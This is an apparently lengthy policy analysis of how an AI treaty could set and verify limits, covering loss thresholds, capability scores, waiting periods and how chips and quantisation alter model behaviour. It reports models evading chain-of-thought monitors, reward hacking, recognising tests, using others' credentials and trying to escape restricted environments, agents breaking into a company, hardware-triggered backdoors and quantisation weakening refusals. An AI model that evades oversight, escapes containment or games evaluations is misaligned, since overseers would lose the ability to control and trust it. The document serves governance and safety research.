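A treaty that banned losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, which is more than the 16.4 points that 机器之心 reports between Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Anthropic's best internal model that November.

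Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on what it can do, but not an upper bound. This is a serious problem for a safety limit based on loss, because governments need to know that permitted models are weak enough, and loss shows only that models outside the limit are strong.

How much this matters depends on where progress is coming from, and that has changed quickly. Caputo (January 2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned AI laws relied on scaling up pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. The warning fits OpenAI's record well, since Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Progress in pretraining then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate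 that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration may partly be a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

OpenAI's best internal model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. At the newer rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks, compared with almost a year and a half at the older rate. A loss limit can therefore constrain developers much sooner than its drafters expected, or barely constrain them while they make progress elsewhere.

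Developers can also easily make a model's loss worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the crude example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token with a Z in it, so its loss is infinite on text containing a Z, yet it may be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that at once. Kaplan lists less obvious methods, such as changing how the learning rate falls near the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. A developer might do some of these for good technical reasons, so auditors would have to judge intent as well as results.

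Kaplan also fears that developers under a loss limit would take smaller pretrained models and apply much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue scores instead of the intended goal. Results from four Claude models that went through the same post-training give his argument some support. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test, so its lower score may only reflect better behaviour when it recognised one.

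OpenAI's main worry, by contrast, is that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning on request better than earlier models did. He expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve along with them.

Larsen and colleagues share many of these doubts but would still support a loss limit if a reasonable third party ran it. They expect auditors to notice the worst manipulation and developers to amend the standard over time. But they think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a treaty with only a loss limit would still allow developers to build one that way, which is what its drafters most wanted to prevent.

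### Scores on tests

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model, starting with a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rule based on test scores is, in principle, neutral about both chips and methods, because any machine that can take the tests gets a score, whether it predicts tokens, refines noise or uses a method not yet invented.

The treaty would also have to specify how the tests are run, because a model's score depends on its tools, its instructions and how much computing power it may use for each question. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public, so the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 (179.4) and GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) may partly reflect the set-up. Inspectors looking for a model's most dangerous capabilities would need to give it the best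 tools and a lot of computing power, and keep adding more of both.

Scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, the model would comply on the central estimate, but its true score could be above the limit. Negotiators could require a model's whole range to be below the limit, which would ban some models whose true scores comply. Or they could ban a model only if its whole range is above the limit, which would allow some dangerous ones. For a ban on systems that could escape human control, the stricter rule makes more sense.

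A treaty might instead limit how fast the score may rise, which would require agreement on a starting trend. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this change came from an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. If so, a yearly allowance based on the industry's leading score would partly reflect which company was ahead.

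Kaplan argues that companies have less reason to manipulate a capability score than a pretraining loss figure. Customers don't buy low pretraining loss, so a developer can make that figure look worse with almost no harm to its business. To lower a capability score, the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to catch the lie. The argument works well for companies that sell their models, but it is much weaker for a state laboratory building a secret military system, because the laboratory has no customers.

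General scores also combine abilities that differ a lot in how dangerous they are. A model could reach the limit by answering chemistry questions well or by being good at evading its overseers. That is a reason to add narrower thresholds, and Kaplan proposes testing directly whether models can escape monitoring and measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Narrow thresholds measure the danger more directly but, unlike limits on loss, they require someone to think of each dangerous ability in advance.

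OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have suggested a more ambitious version, with evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They favour basing the thresholds on loss, alongside other evaluations. But loss, which measures how well a language model predicts the next token, has no natural human reference point because models are already much better than people at this task. A test score is easier to compare with human performance, at least until models get nearly every question right.

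Under a cap on capability, laboratories could keep discovering better methods without breaking the limit, but some of those methods would go unused. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these methods, or that a company could leave the agreement and catch up very quickly. They still think a delay is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. A loss limit would leave somewhat less progress unused than a cap on general capability because it lets post-training continue.

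### A waiting period

Governments could also regulate what developers do, without first agreeing on how capable a model may be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines such rules for American legislation. He argues for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human oversight. His most concrete proposal is that a developer should wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

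A waiting period is attractive as a treaty rule because it applies before harm occurs, everyone can count days the same way, and it would work for a model on any kind of chip. It also gives researchers time to examine a model before it influences the next one.

Defining the rule's terms is harder than doing the arithmetic. Because the rule covers new frontier models, a treaty would have to say how much better a model must be to count as new. That would probably require a capability score, a loss figure or a compute threshold, with all their weaknesses. The parties would also need to decide when training ends. Otherwise, a developer that adjusts a model every week could claim that it was only updating a system whose waiting period had already expired.

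A treaty would also have to define which work must wait. Anthropic exempts research on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that this lets the company decide for itself where safety work stops and capability work begins. The line is hard to draw even in good faith. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning makes the model safer, but it can also help developers train a more capable successor.

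In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the rule into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. A laboratory that finished a better model every month would always have one whose 60 days had just ended, so it would work with a two-month lag but never have to stop.

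These figures depend on one model of how AI research speeds up, and the true delay could be very different. If they are roughly right, the rule would add much less than the extra year or two that Amodei has said would greatly reduce the risk. A four-month delay might still be useful if evaluators spent each waiting period looking for problems and had the power to extend it. Without that power, a dangerous model would still start work, only two months later.

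Amodei's other proposals include risk assessments, tests and audits. Governments can easily check whether a developer has filed a report, but it is much harder to judge whether the report is any good. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that a reluctant company could game such reports, and says that Anthropic itself wrote a framework for California's law separate from its own safety policy. A treaty that required only the paperwork would be easy to obey, and the parties would not learn much from it about the danger.

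### "Always under human control"

The most general approach is to prohibit an outcome. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

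Suppose both governments had put these words in a treaty. An army would probably breach both versions if it launched a drone that could choose targets anywhere for a week and could not be recalled. Most realistic cases are less clear. If an officer approved 400 targets in an hour, with nine seconds for each, a human would be involved but might not control anything. An officer might also approve a whole area in advance and let the machine select targets inside it. Each government could call this human control when its own forces did it.

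The phrase "loss of control" is also ambiguous for civilian systems. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people had set the agents to work, but nobody had told them to attack that company. One government could call this a loss of control, while another could call it an accident with a tool, like a driver losing control of a car, which nobody would treat as a treaty violation by the driver's country. The phrase also leaves unclear whether a state is responsible for a private company's system, and whether a loss of control counts if people regain it an hour later.

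A company that lets AI design its next model is a harder case. Suppose a manager signs off on the work every Friday but no longer understands it. The manager still has formal control, because they could stop the project, but they lack the knowledge to decide when to stop it. They may have lost that knowledge so gradually that no single act looks like a breach.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that in the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. This wording concerns whether people could stay in control of a system, rather than whether they are in control now. A system might obey every order today and still be able to resist if it stopped obeying. The wording is closer to the real fear, but it limits a capability rather than an effect, so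 inspectors would again need a test.

Drafters could make the general promise more useful by attaching specific duties to it. For example, a named officer might have to approve each attack, with enough time and information to refuse. A developer might have to show that staff can shut a system down within a minute, and record every attempt to do so. These duties concern conduct, and an inspector could check whether they are met. The general promise would still cover cases the drafters missed, much as the general ban on chemical weapons covered nerve agents that no schedule listed. The promise would be weak by itself, because uncontrollable AI might leave no government able to complain about a breach.

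### The system has to exist first

With rules about behaviour, as with the capability limits that Scher and colleagues decided against, the first firm evidence of a breach may be the dangerous system itself. Testing also carries some risk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which models used other people's credentials and tried to get out of their restricted environment.

One answer is for a treaty to require tests at regular intervals during training and make developers stop when a model comes close to the limit, so that the first model to exceed it would do so only slightly. Loss can help, because developers can measure it throughout pretraining and forecast its course. Testing works well for abilities that grow steadily, but less well for the tasks in Du's experiments, where models did no better than guessing until their loss crossed a threshold. On tasks like these,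 a model could fail a test at one checkpoint and have a dangerous ability by the next.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it limits what any rule about behaviour can achieve. As models improve, they get better at noticing invented data, inconsistent responses from software tools, and obstacles that seem designed to tempt them, so a test that seemed realistic to earlier models may be obvious to later ones.

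OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how a test worked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is watching. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were, but models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. If this holds more widely, tests may be good enough to rank models but not to measure how often any one of them will misbehave. A treaty could then require each new model to do at least as well as an approved one, but inspectors could not reliably enforce a limit of, say, one serious violation in a million tasks.

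Developers have other ways to find out how models behave. They can monitor models doing real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise, although monitors miss things and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. They can replay real conversations with a new model and use another model to simulate the responses of software tools, but flaws in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test. They can also have AI auditors try many situations, adapting each attempt to how the model reacted to the last. A violation found this way proves that the model can break the rules, but an auditor that finds none may not have tried the situations that would cause one.

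Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors should also be able to train a model further, to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. This could help when a model performs badly on purpose, since auditors would no longer depend on the model's cooperation. But they would need access to the weights, which a government may refuse to give a rival's inspectors.

Pachocki predicts that models will soon, at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, recognise tests more often and that the main current methods of auditing alignment will work less well. A treaty that relied on those methods would therefore need to make developers stop before that range, while inspectors could still learn something useful from the tests.

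## Does the same model behave differently on different hardware?

Inspectors who test a model in one data centre want to know how it will behave in others, which may use different chips. Even with identical weights, the wording of a model's answers often differs from chip to chip, but its average test scores barely change.

Hardware can affect a model in three ways. Different chips and their software round numbers slightly differently. A chip may also lead people to run a model in a shorter number format, which changes the weights. And a chip's speed and memory limit how long the model can reason before somebody needs an answer. So far, the largest measured effects on safety behaviour come from the number format.

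### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and usually round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. After 1, the next numbers BF16 can represent are about 1.0078 and 1.0156, so values in between must be rounded up or down.

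- **Small numbers first:** 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- **Starting from 1:** 1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

The sums inside a model can have thousands of terms. To save time, a chip splits each sum into pieces, works on them simultaneously and combines the results. The fastest way to split a sum depends on the chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a software search for the fastest settings for nine sizes of multiplication on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. The search picked the same settings on all three chips for only three of the nine sizes. NVIDIA's specialised multiplication circuits also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

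*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation that amounts to adding ten thousand copies of 0.0001. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

Different chips sometimes produce identical results. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that several variants of the A100 gave results that matched to the last bit, while an RTX A6000 added numbers in a different order.

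The same chip can also give different answers to the same prompt. Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits its sums, so a user may get a different answer just because the service is busier. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that repeating one multiplication on one GPU gives identical bits every time, so rounding alone can't explain why answers vary. According to a forum summary of the paper, the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers on standard software, but only one after it made the order of addition independent of batch size.

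### How a rounding error changes an answer

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should give the same answer. But when two tokens are almost tied, a different set-up can change which one ranks first. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while in another "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The two answers differed from that word on.

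Cooper and colleagues measured how often this is likely to happen. The leading token is usually far ahead, but at about 1 percent of positions the runner-up is at least 90 percent as probable. Their estimate works roughly like this:

p ≈ ½ × ρ × Δ

chance of a different answer = 1 − (1 − p)^L

Here p is the chance that a change of chip alters a given token, and L is the number of tokens in the answer. Δ is how far the change of chip moves the gap between the top two tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale, and ρ is how common near-ties between them are. The typical Δ was 0.063, and ρ ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. At that Δ and a ρ of 0.1, p is about 0.003, so a 300-token answer would differ about 61 percent of the time and a 2,000-token answer almost always.

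Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on three chips, giving them mathematics and science problems at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the test, the generated text differed between at least two of the chips for 31 to 100 percent of problems.

The researchers then wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every chip. The multiplications matched to the last bit, and only one problem in all the tests still gave different text. But the software can't use the chips' fast multiplication circuits, and without them the H100 lost so much of its advantage that the L40S was often faster. The tests covered only NVIDIA chips, and getting identical results across manufacturers is an open problem. Solving it would matter for an agreement between the United States and China, whose developers may increasingly use different makers' chips.

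### Different words, similar scores

The broadest comparison across manufacturers is Roig (2026), *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, which tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents. Some questions were about people or things absent from the documents, to see whether the models would make up an answer. The study used NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi3, with eight runs for each combination of settings.

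Roig compared seven models on the H200 and MI300X at temperature zero and found that each model's overall accuracy differed by 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points between the two chips. In a further comparison, changing the temperature on one kind of chip made 1.3 to 9.4 times as much difference as changing the chip, and this held for every model. Fewer models were run on Gaudi3, where the largest gap in the reported comparison was 1.45 points, for a small model at a high temperature.

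The rate of made-up answers varied more, but not clearly because of the chip. Qwen3 235B, a large Chinese model, made up answers 2.58 points more often on the H200 than on the MI300X, but two servers with the same H200 chips differed by almost as much, 2.38 points.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, compared both text and scores after repeating an experiment on a different GPU. They moved a small model tuned for research on ageing from an NVIDIA RTX 5090 to an RTX PRO 6000. The tokens differed in about 58 percent of calls. Server load did not explain the differences, because their software kept the order of addition independent of batch size. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point, and all nine of the study's conclusions that they recomputed were unchanged.

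Individual decisions were less stable than these conclusions. Xu and Chen also compared a general-purpose model's multiple-choice answers from two of their studies, one on each kind of GPU. The model chose the same answer on 80 percent of questions, and its two answers were either both right or both wrong on 92 percent. A different model, run twice on the same kind of GPU, gave the same answers to all 799 questions. The change of GPU could plausibly explain the first model's differing answers, but Xu and Chen did not test its effect separately.

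*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) found a similar pattern in a practical task. Replacing an RTX PRO 6000 with an H100 changed 34 of 776 labels. Some of these changes arose because the system read scanned documents differently, but even among 650 items with identical prompts, 30 labels changed. Such changes barely affect an average score when about as many answers improve as get worse.

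The largest accuracy differences in these experiments should be interpreted cautiously. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The length of the model's answers varied far more, with a standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens on the competition. When the researchers used 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on the competition disappeared.

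### When the software is to blame

Some apparent hardware effects have other causes. In Roig's study, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.38 percent of the relevant answers on AMD chips and 6.35 percent on NVIDIA chips. Roig suspects the software, because the AMD servers ran a version about two months older. The difference appeared at only one document length.

Cooper and colleagues traced some differences to an even simpler cause, the date. Llama 3.2's instructions include the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts on different chips. Up to 38 percent of answers differed for this reason alone. The researchers held the date constant in the experiments they reported.

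Faults specific to one kind of hardware also affect users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, under "strict equivalence standards". InfoQ (2025) reports that a fault in the software that translates programs for TPUs still affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks in 2025. The weights had not changed, and the chips were working. Testing the complete deployment configuration might have revealed the problem, but comparing chip specifications would not have.

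### Shorter numbers and weaker refusals

Quantisation means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory or computation. People often quantise a model because their hardware is limited. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original, so it may fit on a laptop or phone that could not hold the original. But 4-bit conversion rounds each weight to one of only sixteen values, which is a much larger change than a rounding error in a sum. Developers usually test the original, while many users run a copy that someone else converted.

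Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests still did so after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. In ten of the 51 combinations of model and format tested, refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, whose quality score rose by 8 points. In the 8-bit versions, refusal rates changed by at most 2.6 points. All the models had about seven billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems.

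But quantisation does not always weaken refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. One test measured how easily the models' refusals could be bypassed, and the other used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often each copy complied.

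| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass test | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant. Llama also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so the fall did not simply mean that the model had become safer.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect, by shuffling the rounding errors in the two models that had changed or replacing those errors with random noise. These altered models moved in both directions, by up to about 7 points, but the average change was close to zero. Scaling up the real errors made the original effect stronger, and reversing their sign seemed to reverse it. So the direction of the change depended on the pattern of errors, which depends on how somebody converts the model.

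This may be why studies of quantisation disagree. Two copies of Qwen2.5-3B both averaged five bits per weight, but one complied 4.1 points more often than the original and the other showed no significant change. How well a copy predicts text also doesn't reliably show whether its behaviour has changed. When Kaya applied the Llama errors at half strength, the model's predictions hardly got worse, but its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. An inspector who measured only prediction would probably have missed the change.

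Even the 8-bit copies got a different verdict from the original on 3 to 10 percent of prompts in the bypass test, though the overall rate of harmful answers stayed about the same. Someone could make the same copy look safer or more dangerous than the original by choosing a few of those prompts.

There is less evidence about large models. In Roig's study, an 8-bit copy of Qwen3 235B was 1.3 points less accurate than the original on the H200 and 2 points less accurate on the MI300X. Both differences are larger than the gap between the two chips when they ran the same version. The study did not measure refusals, so it can't show whether large models lose them as easily as the small ones did.

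### Time and memory to reason

A slower chip can change an answer even if every calculation is identical. Suppose an operator allows 20 seconds for each answer. A system that produces 100 tokens a second can write 2,000 tokens in that time, while one that produces 25 can write only 500.

Xu and Chen gave a small model, SmolLM3-3B, difficult multiple-choice questions and let it reason within a tight limit of 512 tokens. It ran out of tokens on about 90 percent of the questions and scored 9.8 percent. With reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,500 tokens, it scored 35.3 percent. Nearly all the loss came from unfinished answers. This difference was far larger than any gap between chips in Roig's main comparison, but it came from a setting the operator chose.

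Memory is also a constraint, because a chip has to hold the model's weights and data about every token in the conversations it is processing. For an eight-billion-parameter model, Cooper and colleagues saved about a gigabyte of memory, which let the same GPU hold 74,912 tokens instead of 70,832. An operator with less memory must serve fewer users at once, shorten their conversations, add chips or quantise the model. Quantising changes the number format, with the effects on refusals described above.

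Fitting more text into a model's context does not always make the model more reliable. Roig found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points across 26 models when documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One model, GLM 4.6, dropped from 93 percent at 32,000 tokens to 38 percent at 200,000.

These effects are easier to control than rounding. An operator can set the same token limits on two chips and wait longer for the slower one. If the behaviour then matches, the earlier difference came from the time allowed, not from the chip's arithmetic.

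### Rare harmful acts

Studies of average accuracy provide little evidence about rare but serious behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks on one chip and three of every 10,000 on another. The risk is three times as high on the second chip, but the difference is only 0.02 percentage points, less than a tenth of the smallest accuracy gap between the H200 and MI300X in Roig's comparison. Testers would need to run about 78,000 tasks on each chip to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

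*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for rare changes in three small models' refusals when only the batch conditions changed. Automatic scoring flagged 63 cases, but after reading them Kadadekar judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implied a rate of about 0.16 percent.

Across 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. A separate test varied which other requests shared the batch and found no effect on average, but it could only have detected an effect of about 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 individual changes it recorded, 28 were towards unsafe answers, so the result is compatible with a small effect that mostly made answers less safe.

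Kadadekar also repeated 55 cases from the earlier tests on an H100. With standard software, 22 changed again, but none did with software that made the order of addition independent of batch size. The order of addition therefore very likely caused these 22 changes, and such software can prevent them on a given chip.

Refusals also vary on the same hardware. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated harmful requests with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a model's random choices. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1 percent of decisions flipped at temperature 0 and 23.6 percent at temperature 1. A difference between single tests on two chips is therefore weak evidence that the chips caused it. Testers need to repeat the test on each chip to measure how much the answers vary when the hardware stays the same.

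In the experiments on accuracy, switching chips had much the same effect as changing the random seed. It changed which answers were wrong more than how many. This suggests that overall rates will be similar across chips, but the response to a particular dangerous request may still differ. At temperature zero, with fixed batch conditions, a model could refuse that request every time on an inspector's chip and comply every time on the operator's. Repeating the test on the inspector's chip would not reveal the difference.

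AI agents could make the problem worse because they act on their own answers. A different command early in a task can lead an agent to different files, error messages and opportunities to break a rule. The experiments above mostly measured answers to single prompts, so they can't show how often this happens. Such differences can also be deliberate, since Möller and colleagues have shown that someone can make a model's output depend on the hardware that runs it.

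## Can a treaty define alignment behaviour that depends on hardware?

A treaty places duties on governments, but when a duty concerns AI behaviour, the drafters must also specify which thing's behaviour it covers. In the clause "no Party shall permit anyone to deploy an AI model that evades human oversight", the "model" could be the weights alone, the weights on particular hardware, or the whole running system, including its software, instructions, tools and settings. The choice matters only when these behave differently, such as when the same weights refuse a dangerous request on an inspector's chip but comply on the operator's, or when a 4-bit copy complies with requests that the 16-bit original refuses.

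Existing law gives little help. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and found definitions of an AI model scarce and often inconsistent. Many AI laws borrow wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, but one of its 2024 documents describes a model as a component of an AI system, a representation of something, and a function that turns inputs into outputs.

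Sun and colleagues propose that a model is its trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system is one or more models, an interface with the outside world, and the configuration that connects them. On this definition, a model can't behave in any way until somebody adds an interface, so a rule about a model's behaviour has to describe a set-up in which to run it. That set-up could include the chip. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) say that the word "machine" in the EU's definition can include both the hardware and the software that make a system work.

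### The four parts of a substrate

The research project *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* tries to describe more exactly what lies beneath a model. Its researchers point out that anyone who studies a network's weights assumes a fixed architecture, which assumes a fixed operating system and fixed hardware. If a lower layer changes, conclusions about the layers above it may no longer be true. The project divides a substrate into four parts.

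| Part | Meaning | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Everything the set-up can accept | The weights and the user's prompt, split into tokens |
| Semantics map | What behaviour each input leads to | A probability for every possible next token |
| Resource profile | The time, memory, energy and precision available | 16-bit arithmetic and 20 seconds per answer |
| Observable interface | What an outsider can see of the behaviour | Answers to a set of test prompts |

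This account distinguishes having the same code from having the same behaviour, either of which "the same model" can mean. Two programs in different languages can sort every list identically, while a network run from nearly the same code at 32 bits and at 16 bits may give different outputs. The resource profile adds time and memory to the definition, which a drafter thinking only of "weights on a chip" could forget. The observable interface separates what a system does from what its testers see. If inspectors change their test prompts, a model can go from passing to failing even though its behaviour has not changed.

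How similar two networks are can depend on the interface at which they are compared. Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Some networks added angles on a circle, while others found the midpoint between two points on the circle and identified which slice it was in. Both kinds got every answer right. MoSSAIC's measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, is 1 for these two methods if it compares only the answers and 0 if it compares the scores the networks gave to each possible answer.

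A treaty that required "the same behaviour" on every chip would be just as ambiguous. It could mean the same words, the same probabilities or the same rate of rule-breaking. Rounding alone makes the first two unrealistic across chips, so the rate is the sensible thing to regulate. MoSSAIC's account is better as a checklist than as a legal definition, because it gives drafters no way to decide how large a difference in that rate to accept. It also uses "substrate" too broadly for a treaty, including parts of a network's design that most people would consider part of the model.

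### Three draft clauses

Suppose an annex lists forbidden acts, such as disabling a monitor, and sets a limit of one in every 10,000 test tasks. Drafters could apply the limit in three ways:

- **Weights clause.** No Party shall permit anyone to operate a model whose weights exceed the limit when run in the reference configuration described in the annex.
- **Configuration clause.** No Party shall permit anyone to operate a deployment configuration unless that configuration has itself passed the test.
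- **Tolerance clause.** Approval of a set of weights covers every configuration whose rate of forbidden acts is within one in 10,000 of the approved configuration's rate. Any other configuration needs a new test.

Four cases show where each clause runs into trouble.

| Case | Weights clause | Configuration clause | Tolerance clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-bit copy | Unclear whether approval carries over | New test | New test if behaviour shifts too far |
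| Another maker's chip | Approval carries over | New test | Approval probably carries over |
| Ten times more reasoning time | Approval carries over | New test, if the configuration includes a token limit | New test if behaviour shifts too far |
| A device whose learning can't be copied | No weights to approve | A test for every device | No original to compare it with |

Quantising a model to 4 bits changes almost every stored number, so on a strict reading the copy has new weights and needs its own approval. But the copy often keeps the original's name, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes, and its operator will probably say it is the same model. Drafters can't settle this by counting the changed numbers. Coalson and colleagues showed in 2024 that flipping fewer than 25 bits could strip a language model of its safety training. An 8-bit copy has far more changes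 but may behave much like the original.

The tolerance clause is more useful because it addresses how much the behaviour has changed. *Token Arena* (2026) already provides a working scale of this kind. It sends 1,024 fixed prompts to a commercial AI service and compares the output probabilities with those of the model's own developer. A score of 99.5 or more out of 100 counts as faithful, and a score below 95 as quantised or modified. But this scale measures predictions, and Kaya found in experiments that refusals can change while predictions barely do. Kadadekar tested a screening score based more directly on refusals and recommends using it only to pick out copies that need full safety tests, because a copy that looks low-risk on the score may still be unsafe.

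When a model moves to another maker's chip, the weights clause works best, because average behaviour has so far differed little between chips. The configuration clause would require a full test for what is probably a small change. However, a new chip often comes with new serving software, which can affect behaviour more than the chip does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison in which researchers ran identical weights through different serving programs, and the success rate of jailbreaks changed by 8.9 percentage points. If the annex defined a configuration only by its chip and number format, it would not cover a change in serving software.

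The start-up Taalas has built a chip with the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, fixed in its circuits. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chip produces around 10,000 tokens a second for each user, about ten times as many as a GPU running the same model. If an operator allows 20 seconds per answer, the model can use about 200,000 tokens to reason and respond, instead of about 20,000.

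Whether that changes anything depends on the task. Verma gave an eight-billion-parameter model school mathematics problems and varied how many tokens it could write. Its score rose from 5 percent at 128 tokens to 92 percent at 512, but doubling the limit to 1,024 added only about one point. The weights clause would miss a jump like the one between 128 and 512 tokens, because the weights are the same and the test always uses the reference configuration. The configuration clause could miss it too if the annex stated the limit in seconds, since a limit of twenty seconds per answer can allow more tokens on one chip than on the other. The annex should therefore state the limit in tokens.

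### Devices that nobody can copy

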